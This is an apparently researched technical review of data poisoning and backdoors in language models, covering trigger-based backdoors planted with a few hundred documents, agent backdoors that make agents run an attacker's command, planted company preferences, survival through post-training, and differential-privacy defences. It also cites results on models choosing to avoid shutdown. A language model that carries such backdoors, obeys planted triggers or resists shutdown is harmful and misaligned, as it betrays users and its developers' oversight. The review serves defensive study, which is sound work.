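Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on a compute-optimal amount of text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They ran every configuration with three seeds, training 72 models in total.

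Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and turned into random tokens after the trigger. The researchers tested each model on 300 passages of held-out text and again counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50. They chose gibberish because they could measure it at any point in pretraining. A backdoor for harmful requests would show up only after safety training, since a model that has only been pretrained will continue a harmful text with or without the trigger.

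The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents and worked at every size with 250. The approximate perplexity figures below come from graphs published by Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed at a 0.1% rate | Share of tokens in 250 documents | Final rise in perplexity, 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% | 240 |
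| 2 billion | 40 billion | 23,800 | 0.0011% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,300 | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 154,800 | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The smallest model had the highest poison rate but the weakest backdoor, the opposite of what we would expect if clean data diluted the attack. With 500 poisoned documents, the difference in backdoor strength nearly disappeared, and all four model sizes finished with a rise of about 355 to 460.

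The course of training is more informative than the final result. In every successful configuration, the output began to break down after the model had trained on roughly 100 to 250 poisoned documents. By its 200th poisoned document, a run with 250 had trained on twice as much clean text as a run with 500, but the breakdown came at about the same count in both. For the 600-million-parameter model, the count was also similar across runs with different amounts of data, so at this one size it predicted the onset over an eightfold range of poison rates. Attacks with 100 documents failed because the poison ran out before the model had learned the backdoor.

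### Density, timing and decay

Runs of this size are expensive, so Souly and colleagues tested other factors by resuming the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from a checkpoint halfway through its training. The planted behaviour was the switch from English to German. They varied how often a batch contained poison (every step, every second step or every fifth) and what share of that batch was poisoned (10%, 25% or 50%). Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, attack success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on.

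The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned samples to learn the backdoor when poison made up more of each batch. Training adjusts the weights once per batch, which is called a gradient step. A Pythia batch holds 1,024 samples, so at 50% density the model sees 512 poisoned samples in one step, while at 10% it sees the same number over five steps. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned samples, but they leave this for further study.

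The 72 pretraining runs cannot test this suggestion. With 250 documents scattered through billions of tokens, nearly every document falls in its own batch, so the number of documents is almost the same as the number of poisoned steps. The number of steps also cannot be all that matters. In another Pythia test, the model learned the language switch from just four fully poisoned batches, which amount to four steps but about 4,100 samples. The result was the same whether the researchers started from a checkpoint a quarter of the way through training, halfway, or almost at the end, so the amount of clean text the model had already trained on made no visible difference.

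When the researchers continued training on clean data alone for at least 1,700 steps, attack success slowly declined. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison, although every mixture started with a success rate near 100%. They tried only three mixtures and found no clear pattern. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Right after poisoning, the model also sometimes switched language in response to strings that only resembled the trigger, but clean training soon stopped this. On eight standard benchmarks, a poisoned model scored within about one percentage point of the original.

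### Fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public interface. For the language switch, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

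They searched for a simple formula that fitted the GPT-3.5 results and arrived at

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^n_p)

where n is the size of the dataset and n_p the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, raising n from 1,000 to 100,000 adds only about five to the number of poisoned examples needed for any given success rate. Many other formulas would fit nearly as well, as the researchers point out. The one they found for the Pythia runs did not contain the amount of clean data at all.

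Other training settings changed the number of poisoned examples needed much more than the amount of clean data did. On GPT-3.5, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number from 20 to 90. On Llama, the effect of poisoned examples placed entirely at the start of fine-tuning mostly faded by the end, and examples placed at the end had little effect if the learning rate had by then fallen close to zero. The number needed is therefore near-constant only for a given training recipe and behaviour.

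### How far the result reaches

The study tested only three counts, so it could have missed some growth in the number of documents required. If that number rose from just over 100 for the smallest model to 250 for the largest, it grew 2.5-fold while the data grew 22-fold, or roughly as the 0.3 power of the data. The training curves show no sign of such growth. Even at that pace, an attacker would need only about 630 documents in a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's, compared with 3.5 million if the attack required 0.1% of the corpus. It seems safe to conclude that, within this setting, the requirement grows far more slowly than the data.

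The effect of adding data without enlarging the model is less clear. Across the four model sizes, parameters and data grew together, so the larger models may have offset the dilution of the planted documents by learning faster. At a fixed size, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. Developers go much further. The smallest OLMo 2 model, for example, trained on about 135 times the compute-optimal amount. A direct test would train 1-billion-parameter models on increasing amounts of data, with 250 planted documents in each run. Even a run of 2 trillion tokens would take only about 8,300 GPU-hours, or $17,000 at $2 an hour.

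The largest model tested, at 13 billion parameters, is also far smaller than the largest commercial models, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the trend continues at larger sizes. The results at the four sizes give no sign that it is about to stop, but they cover only a twentyfold range.

The behaviours were also simple. Producing gibberish and changing language are abrupt shifts that a model can learn as a single rule, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant vulnerable code or bypass safety training. Harder behaviours may also be less predictable. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, success on one test ranged from 1.9% to 22.4% across three seeds of the same 4-billion-parameter model. Souly and colleagues also didn't test poison without a trigger, such as a planted claim, for which the ratio of false to accurate pages may well matter.

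Three seeds per configuration are enough to show that the gibberish backdoor is fairly reliable, but not to reveal an occasional failure. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) trained image classifiers with one standard backdoor attack and eleven seeds, and the attack fell well short of its usual success rate with three of the seeds.

The study did not measure whether its backdoors would persist through realistic post-training. In a small simulation, the researchers taught the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, and the language switch's success rate fell close to zero. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty was probably always getting any chosen text into a developer's training data, rather than the number of documents.

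### When clean data makes poison work

Both hypotheses assume that adding clean data either weakens poison or has no effect on it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which poison had little or no effect until they added clean data.

Their main experiment used subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output on an unrelated task. They told Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for prompts that contained a particular first name. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. When they mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained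 the name, and never if it did not.

Extra training does not explain the difference. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the full mixture gave 0% German answers, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists gave at most 4%. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers was 0% when none or all were poisoned and peaked at 59% when 30% were. In a second set of runs, the peak rate was lower and occurred at a slightly higher share of poisoned lists, so the position of the peak is approximate.

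The effect also appeared where no subliminal learning was involved:

| Poisoned examples | Behaviour tested, with the trigger present | Poison only | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists (Qwen3-8B) | Answering in German | 0% | 72% |
| Number lists (Gemma 3 4B) | Answering in German | 0% | 99% |
| Outdated bird names (Qwen3-8B) | Writing as if in the 19th century | 8% | 72% |
| Answers that game a grading rule (Qwen3-8B) | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | 7% | 16% |
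| Mislabelled images of digits (small classifier) | Giving the same wrong label to other digits | 10% | 61% |

In the experiment on gaming a grading rule, every training set had 970 examples, so the mixture in the last column contained a fifth as much poison as the set that had almost no effect. The absolute rate of misaligned answers is still low, and the untrained model already gave them about 4% of the time.

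Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so the examples do not show which one goes with speaking German. Training favours small changes to the model, and in this account the smallest change is to tie German to the task, which takes up most of the prompt. Ordinary questions do not involve the task, so the model never answers them in German. Clean lists show the task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation for it.

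The share of the trait that appears on ordinary questions containing the trigger is then

L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)]

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task. The constants a and c represent the resistance to changing what the model does with the task and with the trigger, and c is much the larger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples gives 0.76.

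The experiments support the role of q. Replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data reduced the rate of German answers to 0%. Replacing half of them weakened the effect but did not remove it.

The formula also suggests how this finding fits with that of Souly and colleagues. As n_c grows, the last term vanishes and L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. An attacker should therefore need a fixed number of them once clean data provides plenty of contrast. In pretraining it probably always does, because a web corpus contains a vast amount of ordinary text without the trigger. It also did when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, because they included one refusal of a harmful request for every poisoned example.

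This is stronger evidence against the rate hypothesis than against the count hypothesis, because in this setting an attacker could raise the poison rate by removing clean data and end up with no backdoor. The count hypothesis still needs a qualification, because a given number of poisoned examples may have no effect if the rest of the data doesn't contrast with them. A developer who tests a suspect dataset by training on it alone could therefore miss the poisoning.

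The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned lists. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists had no effect on Qwen3-8B, while 500 produced German answers about 18% of the time. Near that minimum, too much clean data weakened the attack. With 500 poisoned lists, the highest rate in either of two runs fell from 24% with 25,000 clean lists to 2% with 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the backdoor still worked with 400,000 clean lists.

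The decline seemed to begin when batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example, and shrinking the batches had a similar effect. This does not fit easily with the idea that spreading poison over more gradient steps helps. But this threshold cannot be a general rule. At Pythia's batch size of about 2 million tokens, 250 documents in 260 billion tokens is about one per 500 batches, and the gibberish backdoor formed at roughly that density. The two studies differ in behaviour, learning rate and training method, any of which could explain the disagreement.

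Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining. Apart from the image classifier, they used two small models, and in nearly all of those runs trained only a small set of added weights. Their formula also does not explain some results. For example, Gemma 3 4B learned the German backdoor without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned lists.

### Damage to overall quality

For poison that makes a model worse in general, with no trigger involved, the share of the data does seem to matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters at a range of poison rates, most of them higher than a backdoor needs. For each poisoned model they trained a clean one with the same design, token budget and schedule. They then compared the two on clean text:

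Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1

where ε is the poison rate and P is perplexity on held-out text without poison. If the clean model has a perplexity of 20 and the poisoned one 21, Δ is 0.05.

They used two kinds of poison, random text and a switch to French, and in both cases the damage roughly followed a power law:

Δ(ε) ≈ C × ε^a

The exponent a shows how quickly the damage grows. Doubling the poison doubles the damage if a is 1 and quadruples it if a is 2. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers. Both a and C drifted during training and ended higher in the larger models, so no single exponent describes all the runs.

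A smooth theory of training predicts an exponent of exactly 2. Imagine a model with one parameter θ, a clean loss of θ²/2, which is lowest at θ = 0, and a poison loss of (θ − 1)²/2, which is lowest at θ = 1. Training on a mixture minimizes

(1 − ε) × θ²/2 + ε × (θ − 1)²/2

and the minimum is at θ = ε. The poison has moved the parameter by an amount proportional to ε. But the clean loss is flat at its lowest point, so a small move costs very little: the clean loss rises only to ε²/2.

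Halder and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of parameters, as long as both losses are smooth and the clean model sits at a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. The parameters move in proportion to ε, and the loss rises in proportion to ε². Even a more elaborate theory gives only whole-number powers of ε if it stays smooth, so a true fractional exponent means that one of the assumptions fails.

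They suspect the assumption about curvature. A large model has many directions in which the loss is almost flat, and training makes progress along these very slowly. As training goes on, the model learns more of what clean data can teach it in those directions, but the poison also pushes it further along them. Suppose that after a training time T the remaining clean error is proportional to T^(−β) and the displacement due to poison to ε × T^γ. The two are equal when T is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)). Since loss grows with the square of displacement, the damage at that time is proportional to ε^a with

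a = 2β / (β + γ)

which is always below 2. If β is twice γ, for instance, a is 4/3.

Some evidence supports this account. In a model with 168 million parameters, the researchers found many nearly flat directions, distributed roughly as the theory requires. They also solved a simplified regression problem exactly and confirmed its fractional exponents by simulation. Extending this to language models requires several assumptions they have not tested, including that training happened to stop near the time when the two effects balance.

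An exponent between 1 and 2 could also arise because real training stops before reaching a minimum. Away from the minimum, the damage contains a term proportional to ε as well as one proportional to ε², and over a limited range of poison rates their sum can look like a single power law. Halder and colleagues consider the linear term and conclude that it cannot explain the results for their larger models. Runs at much lower poison rates would be a better test, since the exponent should settle at 1 there if the linear term is responsible.

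At the poisoning rates that matter for backdoors, general damage would be very hard to detect under either explanation. The 13-billion-parameter runs used a rate of 0.00016%, about 620 times lower than 0.1%. At that rate, the damage would be about 620 times smaller than at 0.1% if the exponent were 1, and about 380,000 times smaller if it were 2. Both figures extrapolate far below the rates Halder and colleagues measured, but they are consistent with the near-identical benchmark scores of the poisoned Pythia model. An attacker who wanted to degrade a large model's general performance would need to poison a substantial share of its data.

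## Whether poisoning survives post-training

Souly and colleagues planted their gibberish backdoor with 250 documents, but they tested it in models that had only been pretrained, which few people use. Post-training data is smaller and usually cleaner than a web crawl, and an attacker who can only publish web pages has no access to it. If post-training removes a backdoor, the number of documents needed to plant it hardly matters.

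Post-training could plausibly remove a backdoor or leave it intact. It adjusts the weights, which could overwrite what the model learned from the poisoned data. But, as in pretraining, clean text without the trigger does not directly train the model against the backdoor. Reinforcement learning is similarly limited because it can penalize only what the model does during training, and if the trigger never appears, nothing prompts the model to show the planted behaviour.

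### Four attacks followed through post-training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), backdoors in a large model survived safety training, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the researchers had added them by fine-tuning after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues were the first to poison the pretraining data and test whether the effects lasted in the finished chatbot. They trained models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then applied SFT and DPO with public helpfulness and safety data. They counted an attack as persistent if it still had a measurable effect compared with unpoisoned models given the same post-training.

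The gibberish backdoor persisted most clearly. Up to 100% of the finished models' responses were gibberish when the prompt contained the trigger, but their responses to prompts without it were indistinguishable from those of clean models.

The backdoor that makes a model repeat its private prompt also persisted. In the smallest model, it did slightly worse than handwritten requests meant to make a clean model reveal its prompt, and in the larger models it did better.

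The effect of planted comparisons also persisted after post-training. The researchers had poisoned the models with 50 product comparisons and 50 false factual comparisons. On new questions about the same subjects, the poisoned models still favoured the planted answer more often than clean models did.

The fourth attack, a backdoor for harmful requests, failed. Poisoned models were not consistently less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. The models may have been too weak to learn the behaviour properly. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight benchmarks before post-training, compared with 63% for the original OLMo of that size, which had trained on about 20 times as much text.

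Another possible reason is that safety training, which consists largely of examples of how to respond to harmful requests, directly counters this backdoor. Souly and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained against the switch from English to German. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned during fine-tuning, training on 100 German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. Ordinary post-training contains nothing that so directly counters a backdoor that produces gibberish after a rare string.

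Zhang and colleagues tried lower poison rates only for the gibberish backdoor. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% (a million tokens) still had a clear effect after post-training, but 0.0001% (100,000 tokens) did not. The 250-document study used 420,000 tokens, which falls between these two amounts, so the results are compatible, although the million tokens probably came from several thousand shorter documents.

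### A company preference that fades

Graf and colleagues tested how web comments affect a language model. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the compute-optimal amount. The poison was short texts that favoured one company over a rival and contained no trigger. They trained separate models for each of three pairs of companies.

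Each test question had two answers, identical except that the company names were swapped. The score is how often a model assigned a higher likelihood to the answer that favoured the attacker's company. Clean models did so slightly more than half the time. The table shows how many percentage points a poison rate of 0.1% added to the score, before and after instruction tuning on clean data.

| Parameters | Shift before | Shift after |
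|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The smallest model kept 40% of the shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%. With 20 test questions for each pair of companies, a shift of 2.6 points is fewer than two changed answers in 60, so the effect in the largest models is hard to distinguish from zero.

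A fixed poison rate again gives larger models more poison. At 0.1%, the smallest model had about 2.6 million poisoned tokens and the largest 52 million. The lower-rate runs make it possible to compare models of different sizes that had roughly the same amount:

| Poisoned tokens | Parameters | Poison rate | Shift before | Shift after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
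| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 6.0 million | 150 million | 0.1% | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |

Before instruction tuning, models with similar amounts of poison shifted by similar amounts, even though their poison rates differed tenfold. The amount of poison therefore seems to matter more than its share of the data for this attack too, even though the attack has no trigger. The evidence is limited, since each model's poison repeated only 40 questions and answers, and the shift levelled off above a few million tokens. After instruction tuning, the larger model in each pair kept less of the shift. The larger models' greater amount of poison therefore does not fully explain why the shift fades more in them.

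Some of the fading may come from a change in test format. Graf and colleagues tested the base models in the same format as the poison, but the tuned models in a chat format. A preference learned from one kind of text may carry over only partly to another. The results for other formats fit this explanation to some extent. Poison without labels marking questions and answers shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter base model by 18.2 points, but the shift after instruction tuning was −0.3.

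Planted preferences do not always fade in larger models. Those that Zhang and colleagues planted persisted in models with up to 7 billion parameters. If they divided the poison evenly among their 100 comparisons, each had about a million tokens, far fewer than the 52 million that left almost no trace in the largest model here. The two groups used different post-training data, which may have mattered more than model size or the amount of poison.

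### A backdoor that grows

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports the opposite trend with size. The researchers trained Qwen3-architecture models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poison. They then turned each model into an agent using only clean data: about 144,000 examples for SFT, 9,369 preference pairs for DPO and 200 tasks for reinforcement learning. They trained every poisoned model with three seeds.

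One trigger for the attacker's command was a type of ordinary text that can appear in a user's own request. The other was a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The table gives averages over the three seeds at the end of post-training, on about 1,000 prompts for each trigger.

| Trigger | Parameters | Success within 32 attempts | Range across seeds | Success on a single attempt |
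|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

The single-attempt rates rise even more steeply with size than the 32-attempt rates, so counting many attempts does not explain the trend. The trend is convincing for ordinary text, where every 4-billion-parameter run did better than every smaller one. For the rare string, the ranges overlap, and three seeds are too few to be sure of the trend.

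Success depended heavily on the prompt. The rare string worked on 1.8% of single attempts. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, 44% of them would have produced the command at least once in 32 attempts each, but only 10.5% did. On those prompts, about one attempt in six succeeded. An attacker using the rare string would therefore gain little by repeating the same prompt, and more by trying many different ones.

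The backdoor mostly became visible only during post-training. With the ordinary-text trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's 32-attempt rate averaged 30.2% after pretraining, ranging from 1.3% to 85.0% across seeds. It rose to 92.0% after SFT and stayed near that level after DPO (91.3%) and reinforcement learning (92.7%). The researchers explain that the base model had not yet learned the chat format used in the tests. A developer who tested only the base model could therefore miss such a backdoor.

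The controls link the behaviour to the poison. Clean models, trained once per size, never wrote the command. Without the rare string in the test prompts, the poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06% of attempts. On standard benchmarks, the poisoned base models scored within a point of the clean ones on average.

The researchers wrote the poisoned documents in two styles, and the table shows the more effective one. The other style resembled the documents of Zhang and colleagues. At 4 billion parameters, it gave a 32-attempt rate of only 3.2% with ordinary text and 0.0% with the rare string. Both styles used the same amount of poison, so the amount alone is not enough to predict what will survive post-training.

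### Results at lower poison rates

The researchers also lowered the poison rate for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare-string trigger, using one seed at each rate.

| Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Success within 32 attempts | Success on a single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The lowest poisoning rate amounts to about 500,000 poisoned tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250-document study but spread over 2,500 documents. At that rate, the triggered model wrote the command in only about 22 of 32,000 attempts (0.07%). It never wrote the command for the same tasks without the trigger, so this small effect is probably real. The run with a 0.01% poisoning rate had 20 times as much poison, but its backdoor worked slightly less often, which the researchers attribute to chance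 variation between single runs.

In five further runs with 250 documents, covering both triggers and models of up to 4 billion parameters, the finished agents never wrote the command. These runs do not contradict the gibberish result, because the 250 documents came to about 50,000 tokens, an eighth as much text as in the earlier study, and the planted behaviour was more complicated. The paper reports these runs only from SFT onwards, so the backdoor may never have formed. Still, 250 documents are clearly not enough to plant every behaviour.

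The runs with 50,000 documents also complicate the trend with size. In these runs, the smaller models trained on less text, as compute-optimal training requires, and the researchers again used one seed per size. With the rare string, the 32-attempt rate was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. The 1.7-billion result is more than twice the best result for models of this size with ten times as much poison in a corpus two and a half times as large. Either the shorter training left the backdoor stronger, or results vary between runs even more than the three-seed ranges suggest. The paper's statement that success rises with size in every configuration is true only for the runs at 0.1%.

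### Why the trends might differ

The studies of company preferences and agent backdoors differ in almost every respect that might matter:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Graf and colleagues | *Agentic Backdoors* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 604 million to 7 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 0.6 billion to 4 billion |
| Training tokens | 100 billion at every size | 40 per parameter | 100 billion at every size |
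| Poisoned tokens at 0.1% | 100 million | 2.6 million to 52 million | 100 million |
| Trigger | For three of the four goals | None | Always |
| Main measure | Varies with the goal | Which of two answers is more likely | Any success in 32 attempts |
| Post-training | SFT and DPO | SFT | SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning |
| Effect after post-training in larger models | No clear trend, except that they leak prompts more | Weaker | Stronger |

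The gap may look wider than it is because the two effects are measured differently. A clean model never writes the attacker's command, so even a rate of 0.07% stands out, but it already prefers each company about half the time, so a change of 0.07 percentage points in that preference would be too small to notice. By the standard used for the preferences, the agent backdoor at the lowest poison rate would have counted as gone. However, the difference in measures cannot explain why one effect shrinks with size while the other grows.

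The amount of training may explain part of it. The agent models all trained on 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest, so the larger models were less fully trained for their size. Graf and colleagues kept the number of tokens per parameter constant. Halder and colleagues found that sensitivity to poison drifts during training, so comparing finished models can confuse the effect of size with that of training. But Zhang and colleagues also used a fixed 100 billion tokens and saw no general trend with size, although their gibberish backdoor could hardly have shown one because it almost always worked.

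The trigger seems to me too easily treated as the whole explanation, but it probably matters.

The agent researchers suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Larger models may also be better at distinguishing contexts. Such a model would tie the planted command closely to its trigger, which clean training leaves alone. It might also learn to keep opinions from web comments out of its answers as an assistant. The same ability would then strengthen the command attack and weaken the opinion attack. Neither study tested these hypotheses.

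The goal of the attack may also matter, because post-training pushes against some behaviours and not others. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this from larger models, without a trigger. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and added synthetic documents, making up about 1% of the data, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly. They asked the models to choose between two actions, one of which went against their developers' intentions, for example by avoiding shutdown. The base model without added documents chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given good examples and 51% for the model given bad ones.

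After SFT and DPO, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without added documents. The model trained with bad examples also chose it less than 34% of the time. So a general disposition can survive post-training in a model five times the size of Graf and colleagues' largest, at least when post-training encourages the same behaviour. However, the added text was about 100 times as much as their largest dose of poison, and each condition had only one training run. Bad examples added late in training caused a lasting increase in bad choices, so post-training does not always reverse a harmful disposition.

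Backdoors planted after pretraining show no steady trend with model size in how well they survive further training. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that clean fine-tuning cut the backdoors' success rate from 100% to 8% in a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in one with 7 billion and 7% in one with 30 billion. Later reinforcement learning barely changed these rates.

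A direct test would plant the same company preference with and without a trigger, in models of several sizes, and score both versions by comparing the likelihoods of the two answers. Training a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 52 billion tokens takes about 280 GPU-hours, so three seeds of each version would cost roughly $3,400, not counting post-training.

### Longer clean training

Commercial models get far more clean training than the models in these experiments. The agents trained on only 200 tasks during reinforcement learning, and neither they nor Zhang and colleagues' models had any mid-training. Olmo 3's mid-training alone was as long as the latter's entire pretraining. Poison from the web would be scattered through pretraining, so nearly all of it would be followed by a mid-training stage of this length on selected text.

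When Souly and colleagues trained a poisoned Pythia model on clean text, the backdoor weakened slowly. In one run, the decline roughly followed the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of clean training removed about the same amount. They followed it for only about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens, so it is unclear how much of a backdoor would be left after longer clean training.

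## Defences and what they have been shown to do

Membership inference and data poisoning both work because particular texts change the trained model. Differential privacy limits how much any one text can change it, so the same guarantee applies to both attacks. Most other defences address only one attack, and the evidence for them is experimental.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Let D be a training set that contains a text x, and D′ the same set without x. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

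Pr[A(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) in S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The probabilities come from the randomness of training. A small ε means that training with x and training without it produce nearly the same range of models, equally often. The other constant, δ, is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. For any attack, let S be the set of models on which it flags x. The left side is then the attack's detection rate for x, and the probability on the right is its false-positive rate for x, so

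detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Differential privacy with ε = 2 limits an attack's true-positive rate to e^ε, or about 7.4, times its false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an attack can therefore catch at most about 7.4% of members, however many reference models the attacker trains. If one candidate in 500 is a member, at most 1.5% of the flagged texts will be members.

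This limit is loose compared with what attacks achieve on ordinary models. In the rerun of OLMo 2, which had no such protection, the reference ratio identified only 3.8% of documents at the same false-positive rate. The guarantee is more valuable for unusual texts that a model would otherwise memorize strongly, because it holds for every text, not just on average.

It weakens quickly for groups of texts. Applying the definition once for each of k texts gives

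Pr[A(D) in S] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[A(D′) in S] + δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

where D′ now lacks all k of them. With ε = 2 and 1% false positives, the limit on detection rises from 7.4% for one text to 55% for two. For three it exceeds 100%, so it rules out nothing.

Differential privacy guarantees protection against a single poisoned document, but it gives no useful guarantee against the attack that Souly and colleagues demonstrated. With 250 poisoned documents, the bound on the probability of a working backdoor multiplies the probability that one would arise by accident by e⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁷. Even if a backdoor would almost never arise by accident, the resulting bound is too large to be useful.

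### VaultGemma

The usual training method is a modified form of gradient descent. The program computes an adjustment to the weights for each training sequence and shrinks any adjustment longer than a fixed length C down to C. It then sums the adjustments and adds random noise with standard deviation σC in every direction. One sequence can shift the sum by at most C, and the noise helps to hide a shift of that size.

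Google used this method, with σ of about 0.61, to pretrain a model with 1 billion parameters. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which can be much shorter than a document. A book of 98,000 tokens, the average length in the copyright-trap experiment, would fill about 96 sequences, so the guarantee gives no meaningful bound for the book as a whole. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit under the guarantee.

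In a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that in practice the model essentially does not know a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally learn one that appears in many. Presumably it can also learn a false claim planted on many pages.

Private training needs very large batches to keep the noise small relative to the combined adjustments. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps with batches averaging about 518,000 sequences, for a total of about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes over a dataset of 13 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, this took about 2,600 times as much computation as a compute-optimal run for a model of this size.

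The model is still much less capable than a recent model trained without privacy protection. The first four rows below are Google's benchmark scores. The last two are from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026). For those two, each model wrote encyclopedia articles, and software checked what percentage of its claims the real articles supported.

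| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Supported claims, articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Supported claims, articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

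Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier, which is roughly right, although GPT-2 clearly beats it on HellaSwag. VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 on the science articles, even though they all date from after GPT-2's training. Gemma 3 is a newer design, so privacy does not explain the whole gap between it and VaultGemma. But Ramesh and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on VaultGemma's data mixture without privacy, and it scored 49.4 and 50.3 on the two sets of articles. It has about twice as many parameters as VaultGemma, which may account for some of its lead.

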